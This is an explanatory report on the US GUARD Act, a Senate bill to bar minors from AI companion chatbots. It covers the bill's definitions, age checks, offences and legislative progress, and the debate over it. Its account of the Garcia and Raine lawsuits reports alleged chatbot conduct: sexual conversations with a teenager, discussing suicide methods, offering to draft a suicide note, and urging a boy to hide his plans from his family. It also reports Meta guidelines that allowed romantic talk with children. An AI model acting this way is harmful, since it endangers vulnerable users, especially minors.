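# The GUARD Act: the US Senate bill to ban AI companion chatbots for minors

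## What the GUARD Act would require

The GUARD Act (S. 3062) is a United States Senate bill that would bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a friendship, romance or other personal relationship with the user. The name stands for Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced it with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, on 28 October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill and approved the new text 22–0 on 30 April 2026. It has been awaiting a vote of the full Senate since May.

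The sponsors have in mind products like Character.AI, which The Fulcrum names as a popular companion platform. A user picks or invents a character, such as a figure from a television series or a boyfriend, and exchanges messages with it for as long as they like. Software generates every reply in character. General assistants such as ChatGPT can also play a character if asked, which makes it hard to write a legal definition of companion chatbots.

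The official print, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), contains both the bill introduced in October 2025, which is struck through, and the amended bill that replaced it. Hawley offered the replacement as the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). The two versions have the same basic structure but differ considerably in whom they would affect.

### Which products count

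The amended bill defines an AI chatbot as software that accepts open-ended input and gives adaptive responses that are not fully predetermined. The definition excludes a narrow tool if both its responses are "limited to contextualized replies", a phrase the bill does not define, and it cannot respond on topics outside one narrow purpose. The committee made few changes to this part of the bill.

It did rewrite the definition of an AI companion. Under the introduced bill, an AI companion was any AI chatbot that gave adaptive, human-like responses and was "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. Practically every modern chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses, so the weight fell on the design. The amended bill has a test of conduct instead. The chatbot must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship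 or emotional interaction" with the person using it, and it must also do at least one of the following:

- show persistent affection for the user, or attachment to the user;
- engage in interactions "involving emotional disclosures from the user";
- keep up a persistent identity or character while presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

This is narrower in one way, because a human-like manner and a broadly sociable design are no longer enough. It is also wider, because under the amended bill a company has a much weaker case if it argues that it never designed its product as a companion.

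The committee also narrowed which companies the bill covers. The introduced bill covered anyone who owned, operated or made available an AI chatbot to people in the United States. The amended bill covers only those who make one "publicly available to end consumers", which should exclude, for instance, a firm that runs a chatbot only for its own staff.

Almost all the other requirements depend on whether a product is an AI companion. Companies that offer AI companions would have to check ages and keep minors out. Companies that offer other AI chatbots would have to make certain disclosures to users and would be subject to the two criminal offences, but would not have to check ages. Several news reports got the age checks wrong. K-12 Dive, a trade publication for schools, reported after the committee vote that the bill would require age verification for all users of AI chatbots, and Medill,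 Northwestern University's journalism school, reported the same. Both descriptions fit the introduced bill, but the account and age-check duties in the amended bill apply only to AI companions.

Three invented products show how the definitions would work.

A role-play pirate captain who greets the user by name and picks up yesterday's conversation is an AI companion under both versions of the bill. It meets the introduced bill's definition because its makers designed it for simulated companionship, and the amended bill's because it has a persistent fictional identity within something like a continuing relationship. A pirate who appears in a single text adventure and shows no interest in the player is a less certain case, because the amended bill requires a simulated relationship or emotional interaction as well as a character.

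Suppose a 15-year-old who uses a general assistant for homework types one night that classmates are bullying her and that she cannot sleep. The assistant replies with sympathy and suggests that she talk to an adult she trusts. Under the introduced bill, the company could argue that it had designed a general tool, though the government could have cited the words "facilitate" and "therapeutic communication" in response. Under the amended bill, the assistant has plainly engaged in an interaction involving an emotional disclosure. The dispute would then be over the opening condition, specifically whether a sympathetic reply simulates an emotional interaction and whether "sustained" applies to "emotional interaction" or only to "interpersonal relationship". If it applies to both, one night's exchange is not enough to meet the condition, although months of nightly confiding might be. If it applies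 only to the relationship, a single exchange could be enough.

That adjective matters because the definition applies to a whole chatbot rather than to individual conversations. The bill sets no minimum number or share of emotional exchanges. If a general assistant counts as an AI companion because some users confide in it, the company would have to verify the age of all its users, adults included, and bar every minor, including those who only want help with algebra. A company could try to avoid this by making the assistant deflect personal talk, an outcome that critics of the bill fear.

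The third product is a shop's service bot. If it can only discuss orders and returns, it probably falls outside both versions of the bill. But many such bots run on general language models, and if this one will also write a poem on request, it is hardly "unable" to leave its narrow purpose, so it counts as an AI chatbot. Under the introduced bill, the shop would then have had to make every customer open an account and prove their age before asking about an order. Under the amended bill, it would only have to give them disclosures. A customer who writes in distress about a lost wedding dress does make an emotional disclosure, but offering a refund is far from simulating an emotional interaction.

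### Accounts and proof of age

Nobody could use an AI companion without an account. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing AI companion account, and they could restore each one only after verifying that its holder was an adult. New users would go through the same check when they signed up. The bill as introduced would have applied these requirements to all AI chatbots.

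The committee spelled out what counts as proof. The introduced bill named government-issued identification and then any other commercially reasonable method that could "reliably and accurately" identify adults and keep minors out. The standard in the amended bill is "reasonable certainty" that the user is an adult, and the list of examples is longer:

- a government-issued identity document, or another form of identification that authentic documents back up;
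- age information from an account at a bank or other financial institution, such as a credit card account;
- age information from the user's account for a phone's or computer's operating system;
- age information from an app store account;
- any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether a user is an adult.

Age information from a bank, operating system or app store counts only if it is based on a verified identity document. A user might therefore not have to show the companion company a document such as a passport, but someone would have to have checked one. The bill neither names nor rules out age estimation, for example from a face scan, so it is unclear whether the last item allows it. A company relying on age estimation would have to defend its accuracy around the age of 18, where it matters most.

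Both versions bar companies from relying only on a tick-box or a typed birth date to verify age, and from treating a user as an adult because the user shares an IP address or device with an adult. The committee dropped a rule that would have made every user complete every verification method a company used.

Companies would also have to re-verify user accounts "periodically", with no interval given. This is the bill's only repeat check. Neither version would require users to prove their age at each conversation, although some reports say so. The phrase "at the initiation of each conversation" comes from the bill's disclosure rules.

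A company could hire a contractor to verify users' ages but would remain liable for the result. The committee added a ban on contractors that are based in, organised under the laws of, or closely affiliated with a "covered nation", which defence procurement law defines as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

A company may collect only the minimum data it needs to verify that a user is an adult or to comply with the law. It must protect the data against unauthorised access, encrypt it in transit and keep it no longer than is reasonably necessary for those purposes. It may not sell, share or transfer the data to any other entity. The committee closed an obvious gap by extending these duties to contractors, but two problems remain. Companies must re-verify accounts indefinitely, so the need to "maintain compliance" could justify keeping some records for a long time. The ban on transfers is also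 hard to reconcile with permission to use a contractor, who has to report something back. Reporting only "adult" or "not adult" might solve that, if such an answer does not itself count as age verification data.

### Disclosures, and the ban itself

The disclosure rules apply to every AI chatbot offered to consumers, regardless of the user's age. At the start of each conversation, the chatbot must clearly tell the user that it is an AI system, not a human. Its makers must program it not to claim to be human or answer deceptively when a user asks whether it is. The bill as introduced would have required the chatbot to repeat the notice every 30 minutes, but the committee removed that requirement.

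The bill no longer requires chatbots to remind users during long conversations that they are not human, but it still requires recurring reminders about credentials. Every AI chatbot, including the shop's bot that writes poems, would have to tell users at the start of a conversation and "at reasonably regular intervals" afterward that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that they should consult a licensed professional. Chatbots also could not represent themselves, directly or indirectly, as licensed professionals such as therapists, physicians or lawyers.

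The ban is a single sentence in section 6. If the age verification process determines that a person is a minor, the company must stop that person from accessing or using any AI companion that it makes publicly available to consumers. The bill makes no exception for older teenagers, and neither a parent nor a therapist could authorise a minor's use. It imposes no duty or penalty on minors or their parents.

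Under section 6, a company's duty depends on the result of the age check, not the user's true age. If a 16-year-old passes a sound check using an older sister's card, the company has not obviously broken section 6. If the check was poor, the government could proceed under section 5, which sets the age-check duties.

### The two offences

Section 4 would add a chapter on artificial intelligence to the federal criminal code, with two offences. Both apply to all AI chatbots, so a company that offers a general assistant but no companion could commit them. For either offence, the company must know the relevant fact about its chatbot or act with reckless disregard for it, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk that it is true.

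The committee's largest change to the first offence was to what the chatbot must do. Under the introduced bill, it was enough that the chatbot "poses a risk of soliciting, encouraging, or inducing minors" to engage in, describe or simulate sexually explicit conduct, or to make or send images of it. Any chatbot that generates free text poses some such risk, and a developer who tested for it, found it small and released the product anyway might have worried that its own records would prove its guilt. Under the amended bill, the chatbot must actually engage minors in sexually explicit conduct, describe or simulate it to them erotically, or make certain erotic material available to them. Risk is still relevant to the company's state of mind, but a prosecutor would first have to prove that the chatbot does one of these things.

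The second offence concerns suicide, self-injury and violence. The bill as introduced covered chatbots that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" any of these, whatever the user's age. The amended bill changes the verbs to "solicits, induces, or coerces", adds homicide, and applies only when the user is a minor. A company whose chatbot talked a 30-year-old into suicide would no longer commit this offence, though it might still be liable under other laws.

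The committee also deleted "design" and "develop" from both offences, so that only making a chatbot publicly available would be a crime. A laboratory that builds a model but never releases it would not be liable under section 4. The committee raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence, a change that K-12 Dive's report does not reflect. Neither version provides for prison.

### Penalties, enforcement and state law

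The US Attorney General could sue for an injunction, restitution and civil penalties over breaches of the ban or of the account, age-check and disclosure rules. The committee also raised the maximum civil penalty, from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. But it reduced the Attorney General's powers by cutting a clause that gave the power to issue subpoenas and compel testimony under the Act, and by adding that regulations may not impose requirements the Act does not expressly authorise.

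Under the bill, each violation "shall be considered a separate violation", but the bill does not define what counts as one. Suppose a company leaves 1,000 AI companion accounts unverified. If each account is a violation, the maximum penalty is 1,000 × $250,000, or $250 million, compared with $100 million under the introduced bill. If the violation is the single failure to run a proper verification process, the maximum is $250,000. If a court counted each account as a new violation every day, the maximum after 30 days would be $7.5 billion. A judge could award far less, but a company deciding how strictly to check ages would have to plan for a very wide range of penalties.

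State attorneys general could also sue in federal or state court, but only for an injunction to stop a company's violations, not to collect the federal penalties. The bill gives families no right to sue.

State laws would remain in force if they are "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the GUARD Act, so states could set stricter rules. Comparing protections may be difficult, though. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), California's Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to keep protocols for users in crisis, give parents controls and let outside auditors examine how safe the product is for children. The GUARD Act lacks these protections but would ban companion chatbots for minors, and it includes no method for ranking one kind of protection against the other.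 A company could presumably obey both laws.

The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, with no phase-in. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the accounts would freeze on 29 June 2027. The committee added a severability clause, so that if a court struck down one part, such as the age checks, the rest would stand.

### Progress in Congress

The introduced bill, copied in AGORA's *S3062 GUARD Act 2025* (2025), lists five cosponsors alongside Hawley: Blumenthal, Katie Britt, Mark Warner, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. By May 2026 there were 19, 13 Democrats and six Republicans, an unusual spread for a bill that regulates technology companies. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

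On 11 May the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, reported the amended bill to the Senate, which placed it on the legislative calendar as No. 406. This makes the bill eligible for debate but does not require anyone to schedule it. Grassley did not include a written report, according to *GUARD Act* on the bill tracker Congress Docket. Such reports usually explain what a committee meant by its wording, so a court would have one less aid for interpreting "emotional disclosures".

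Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 8623, on the day of the committee vote. It went to the Judiciary Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, 2026). BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists eight sponsors, and its summary of the House bill still includes civil penalties of up to $100,000 and periodic reminders that the chatbot is not human. The House sponsors therefore appear to have worked from a text closer to the Senate bill as introduced. Both chambers would have to pass the same text before it could go to the president.

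Britt urged the leaders of both parties to bring the bill to the floor quickly. Blumenthal was warier and told the committee to expect continued opposition. "They will be relentless and tireless," he said, according to Roll Call. The bill had not received a floor vote by early December 2026. Congress had spent much of the autumn on other AI questions. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing in September for a vote on another of their bills, which would create a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would take no action on AI before a recess that ran past the November election. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, Lau and colleagues write.

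The annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, is the bill most likely to carry child-safety measures at the end of a session. But the measure that *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes as part of the Senate's package is another Hawley bill, written with Richard Durbin, which would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. On 25 November, Congress had three weeks left for a long list of business, with government funding at the top, according to *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame duck* (Hagen, 2026). A stand-alone bill could still pass quickly if no senator objected; otherwise it would need floor time and, in practice, 60 votes.

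The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Hawley and Blumenthal, whose terms both run beyond that date, could reintroduce the GUARD Act, possibly with the amended wording. It would get a new number and go back to committee, and the 22-0 vote would not carry over.

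## The case for a ban: deaths, lawsuits and official inquiries

Supporters of the GUARD Act build their case mainly on the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine. Each boy's family sued the company whose chatbot he had been using. A parent of each testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and both mothers watched the Judiciary Committee approve the bill the following April, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that backs it. Chat logs record much of what the chatbots wrote, but neither lawsuit has produced a verdict on whether the chatbots caused the deaths or whether the companies are to blame.

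### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, where he talked to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, in federal court. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had just rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

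Garcia alleged that her son became emotionally dependent on the character and that their conversations turned sexual. Her lawyers argued that the product passed itself off as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist, and that the company had few if any means of protecting him or alerting an adult (LegalReader, *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother*, 2026). Garcia told the committee in April 2026 that when Sewell shared suicidal thoughts, the bot encouraged him to "come home" to it instead of seeking help (Fox News, *Hawley champions GUARD Act*).

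Her main claim was product liability, under which a manufacturer must pay for injuries a defective product causes. She also claimed negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) and wrongful death, which lets relatives sue over a death someone else wrongly caused. The remaining claims were intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and breach of Florida's law on deceptive trade practices.

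The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that Character.AI is a service whose output the First Amendment protects as speech. Google also said it had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* describes. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so Conway did not rule on whether the chatbot had harmed Setzer.

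A jury was due to consider that question in November 2026, but the parties told the court on 7 January that they had agreed to settle. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC17 News reported. The parties did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement is weak evidence either way, since companies settle when they expect to lose but also to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

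Character.AI entered bankruptcy proceedings in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project, describes how Adam's use of ChatGPT changed. In September 2024 he asked about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs. By late autumn he was writing that he felt lonely and that life was meaningless. In December he told ChatGPT that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible.

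The Raines allege that ChatGPT went on to discuss suicide with him for months. They say it gave him information about methods, sometimes with crisis resources, and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that it drew him away from his family. After he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he chose to show, and added, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it from them.

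His parents blame the design of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI launched in May 2024. They point to its lasting memory of personal details, human-like mannerisms, and tendency to agree with users and prolong conversations. They allege that OpenAI knew these features would endanger minors and released the model anyway. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them. The family argues that the company already had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

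The complaint contains seven claims. Two allege strict product liability, for defective design and failure to warn, and two allege negligence on the same grounds. The others are unfair competition, wrongful death, and a "survival action", which lets a family pursue a claim that the dead person could have brought. Strict liability would help the Raines because they would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, only that ChatGPT was defective, for example because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, and that the defect caused Adam's death.

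In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death (Claims Journal, 2025). The company cited messages in which Adam said that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or people he trusted more than 100 times. It also argued that he had violated its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

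OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint contained only selected portions of the chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, so outsiders may eventually be able to check both accounts.

The case was still pending in December 2026. A California court had joined it with 11 similar suits in February, and by 1 December the group had grown to 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, and if the court agrees, the strict liability claims would fail. The negligence claims could still go ahead, but the families would have to prove that OpenAI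 failed to take reasonable care.

One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. He too had started using ChatGPT partly for schoolwork. His father alleges that it took on the role of a philosophy mentor, introduced dark existential ideas unprompted and romanticised death. Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

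### The September 2025 hearing

Hawley chairs the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which held a hearing on chatbots on 16 September 2025. Three parents and two experts testified.

Matthew Raine said ChatGPT had gone from homework helper to confidant to "suicide coach". He wanted OpenAI to guarantee that the product was safe or take GPT-4o off the market. Garcia told the senators that chatbots built to seem human had sexually groomed her son. *Google and Character.AI negotiate first major settlements in teen chatbot death cases* quotes her telling the Senate that companies must be "legally accountable when they knowingly design harmful AI ...".

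The third parent, a mother from Texas, testified as Jane Doe. She said her autistic teenage son had become paranoid and begun to harm himself after using Character.AI, and was living in a residential treatment centre. She also said the company had tried to force the family into private arbitration and to cap its liability at $100, which Character.AI disputed. She asked Congress to require safety testing before release and to protect families' right to sue.

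Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, described tests in which companion chatbots gave harmful replies to researchers posing as teenagers. His organisation had already concluded that nobody under 18 should use such products. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association said that adolescents become highly sensitive to social approval before their self-control has matured, and that time with an agreeable chatbot deprives them of practice at dealing with real people. He asked for research funding, stronger privacy protection and a rule against chatbots posing as licensed professionals.

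Hawley later traced the bill to a conversation after a hearing on the subject, when Britt asked him why Congress could never do anything to protect children (Office of Senator Katie Britt, *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). He introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after the September hearing. The bill includes Prinstein's rule on licensed professionals and the age limit that Common Sense Media favoured, but it does not require testing before release or give parents like Garcia and Doe a new right to sue.

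### Meta's guidelines and the FTC study

The parents' evidence concerned two companies. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked document from a third, much larger company, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The document contained internal guidelines that set out for staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots could acceptably write. They permitted a chatbot "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the passages were errors, inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

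Hawley opened an investigation the next day. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, he demanded every draft of the guidelines, a list of the products they covered, safety reviews and incident reports, and the names of the people responsible for the policy. He also asked what Meta had told regulators about its protections for children, and set a deadline of 19 September. Britt, Hawley, the Democrat Brian Schatz and other senators sent Meta a separate letter about the reports. Hawley does not appear to have published any findings from his investigation, so the public evidence is still limited to what Reuters obtained and what Meta conceded.

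Meta's document is unusually good evidence because it does not depend on a plaintiff's account. The company had written that romantic talk with children was acceptable, and it changed the rule only after a journalist called. The document does not show how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations or what effect they had.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, set out to collect that sort of information from the whole industry. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to demand answers from companies without accusing them of breaking the law. The FTC asked how they:

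- make money from user engagement;
- develop and approve characters;
- test for harm before and after release, and reduce it, particularly for children;
- inform users and parents about risks and the intended audience;
- enforce their own age limits;
- use and share what people disclose in conversation.

The FTC does not appear to have published a report on the answers. In December 2020, the agency ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions, but it did not publish its report until September 2024. On that timetable, Congress would have to decide on the GUARD Act well before seeing the results.

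### From the record to an age line

Supporters argue that companies design companions to create attachment, that minors are less able than adults to resist it, and that companies cannot be trusted to limit engagement because they profit from it. They conclude that the law should ban companions for under-18s instead of asking companies to make companions safe for children. Hawley, Blumenthal, Britt, Murphy and Warner each made parts of this argument when they launched the bill, in *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). So did RAINN, the anti-sexual-violence organisation, whose vice president Stefan Turkheimer accused companies of encouraging children to use chatbots that mimic affection. More than 400 parents wrote to the committee before the vote, urging it to act.

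Hawley calls what the chatbots did "the worst kind of grooming" and says a human who did the same would be in jail. The comparison helps explain why he wants a ban. The law prohibits grooming children outright, and if simulated affection from a company's product is the same kind of wrong, better safeguards are not enough. But the comparison fits the sexual conversations in Garcia's suit much better than it fits a character that helps a lonely 16-year-old practise small talk, and the ban would cover both.

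The evidence on profit is less clear than the senators suggest. Murphy said that companies want to "maximize their profits by addicting our kids", but Character.AI had no revenue when investors valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023, and it is now bankrupt. The Raines describe a more plausible incentive, alleging that OpenAI sought users' emotional reliance to dominate the market and that its valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion after it launched GPT-4o. A company can have a strong reason to keep teenagers talking long before it makes any money from them. The FTC's question about engagement bears directly on this incentive, so the missing report leaves a real gap in the evidence.

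The argument for a ban over safeguards depends largely on distrust of the companies. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" Blumenthal told the committee. Britt argued that companies able to build such powerful machines could also stop them from encouraging self-harm, and had to be made to do so. If they can, Congress could require safe behaviour and let teenagers keep their access. To justify a ban, supporters must also believe that a regulator could not tell good safeguards from bad ones until a child had been harmed. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case gives this view some support. If ChatGPT really did direct Adam to help more than 100 times, one common safeguard worked repeatedly and he still died. Stronger measures, such as ending the conversation or alerting his parents, might still have worked.

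The argument for a ban is weakest where it moves from a few terrible cases to a rule for every minor. The lawsuits show, at most, that a chatbot can contribute to a death, not how often this happens. Hawley has said that more than 70 percent of American children use these products. That figure measures use, not harm, and seems to draw on research by Common Sense Media, according to Harrison Dupré in *New Law Would Prevent Minors From Using AI Chatbots*. Comparing the 33 coordinated suits with the more than 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2026 (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026) would not help either, because most of those people are not American teenagers and many bereaved families may never read their child's chats, let alone sue.

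Chatbot use before a suicide may also be a coincidence. Suppose that 10 million American teenagers use chatbots and that they die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, roughly the national rate for 15- to 19-year-olds. About 1,000 of them would die each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some would have written about their despair to a chatbot beforehand. The Raine and Garcia cases are stronger evidence of harm, because the families can point to particular replies that seem to have made things worse. But only a study comparing similar teenagers who did and didn't use companion chatbots could estimate how many deaths a ban would prevent, or whether it would cause some by cutting off teenagers who get help from a chatbot.

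The lawsuits also fit poorly with an age limit of 18, because some involve adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages in five wrongful-death claims from the plaintiffs' motion to coordinate the cases: 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Supporters can reply that the law often protects children from things that also harm adults, such as tobacco. Prinstein's testimony gives a reason to treat teenagers differently from adults, but no reason to set the limit at 18 rather than 16.

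It is unclear whether the ban would have covered Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT, a general assistant. The amended definition leaves the status of general assistants open, although Medill News Service reported after the committee vote that the bill distinguishes AI companions from chatbots like ChatGPT. The Raines' account would support treating ChatGPT as a companion, since Adam confided in it for months and it called itself his friend.

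Either reading is a problem for supporters. If ChatGPT counts as a companion, minors would lose it for schoolwork too, and if it does not, the ban would miss the product at issue in Raine, Habib and the other coordinated suits. The bill's offence on suicide could still apply to OpenAI, but only if prosecutors proved knowledge or reckless disregard. Whether the ban covers ChatGPT matters more now than when Hawley introduced the bill, because the best-known companion company is bankrupt and the largest group of pending lawsuits concerns a general assistant.

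## The case against a ban: identity checks, free speech and lost benefits

The bill's opponents also worry about the uncertainty over whether ChatGPT is a companion, because a company that cannot tell whether its chatbot is covered may shut minors out to be safe. Opponents include the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, as well as free-speech lawyers, think tanks and technology trade groups. Some of their complaints no longer apply, because many of them wrote before the committee changed the bill and at least one kept quoting the old text afterwards.

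### Scope

In the week of the committee vote, EFF warned that the bill as introduced could stop a student from asking a homework tool about algebra, or a teenager from returning a purchase through a shop's chat window. It could also have put age checks on search engines that use AI. EFF argued that a homework tool that replies "good question", or a service bot that apologises, could count as facilitating interpersonal interaction under the original definition. A company facing steep penalties would rather block minors than argue the point in court.

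NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Snap, also attacked the bill as introduced. In a letter to the committee on 23 April, it predicted that if an airline or a fast-food chain offered a chat feature, everyone visiting its website would have to hand over personal information, even if they never opened the chat (NetChoice, 2026). This was an exaggeration, since that version required accounts and proof of age only from people who used the chatbot. NetChoice also called the bill "a wholesale ban on AI use for under-18's", although the ban covered only AI companions.

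The committee dealt with most of this by limiting the age checks to companions. EFF welcomed the change but argued that the amended definition might still cover a service bot that recognises a customer's frustration and responds with empathy. That example is weak, because expressing sympathy over a late parcel hardly simulates a relationship. A general assistant that a teenager confides in every night is a much stronger example, and the amendments made its position worse.

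Hawley replies that the bill does not ban children from chatbots, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*. That is true of the text, but EFF's argument is about how companies would respond to it. The committee has raised the maximum penalty, so a small developer with no legal department might well decide that teenage users are not worth the risk.

### How age checks work and fail

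EFF's objection to age checks largely applies to the rewritten bill too, because adults would still have to prove their age to use a companion chatbot, usually with an identity document.

In a typical document check, the user photographs a driving licence or passport and then takes a selfie. Software looks for signs of forgery, reads the birth date and compares the selfie with the document's photo, partly to catch teenagers who have borrowed a parent's licence. This works well if the document is genuine, but it gives whoever runs the check the user's name, face and date of birth.

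If a bank or an app store confirms a user's age, the user does not have to upload an identity document again. The bank has already seen its customer's document, so it can confirm that the customer is an adult, ideally without sharing anything else. But the confirmation applies to the account holder, who may not be the person typing. A 14-year-old using a parent's unlocked phone could be mistaken for the parent.

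Software can estimate a person's age from their face without an identity document, though it is unclear whether the bill allows this. The software is trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested six such programs in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024). The average error on visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years, and the programs were usually less accurate on women's faces than on men's.

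With an average error of three years, face estimation would pass about 40 percent of people who have just turned 17 as 18 or older, assuming the errors follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age. Requiring an estimated age of at least 25 would reduce that to about 2 percent, but roughly 90 percent of 20-year-olds would also fail and have to show a document. Face estimation therefore mostly spares people well past 18 from having to show one.

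In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attacker had broken into a customer-service contractor's system and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had sent the documents to appeal decisions about their age. EFF complained that the GUARD Act as introduced offered no appeal when age estimation is wrong, and the amended bill offers none either. But an appeal usually requires sending someone a document, so adding one would increase the risk of a breach.

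EFF also says that millions of Americans lack current identification. The number depends on what the check requires. Rothschild, Novey and Hanmer estimated in *Who Lacks ID in America Today?* (2024) that nearly 21 million adult citizens had no current driving licence, but only about 2.6 million had no government-issued photo identification. The second figure is closer to the number the bill would shut out, because an old address does not matter if the check only has to show that someone is an adult. Some of these people could use another accepted method, though those without documents often have no bank account either.

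A few of the critics' claims go beyond the bill's text. EFF writes that state officials could enforce the fines, but the bill would let state attorneys general seek only injunctions. NetChoice vice president Amy Bos said in *Senate Judiciary Should Oppose Digital ID Mandate for Chatbots* that users would have to re-verify each time they used a service, but the bill says "periodically".

The loss of anonymity is a stronger objection. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, asks in RealClearWire's *Senate’s Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026) whether someone in an abusive relationship would still seek a chatbot's advice if she had to identify herself first. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that takes no position on legislation, made the same point to Medill about people with sensitive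 medical questions. Under the amended bill, both groups could still ask a chatbot anonymously, as long as it did not count as a companion. People who wanted a companion's more personal conversation would have to trust the company and its contractor with their identity.

The bill includes data-security rules, but Alex Padilla, a California Democrat who voted for it, told the committee that its age checks still raised privacy and security concerns and needed fine-tuning.

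### The First Amendment

When someone challenges a law on free-speech grounds, the court first decides how demanding a test to apply. It usually applies strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy, the law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

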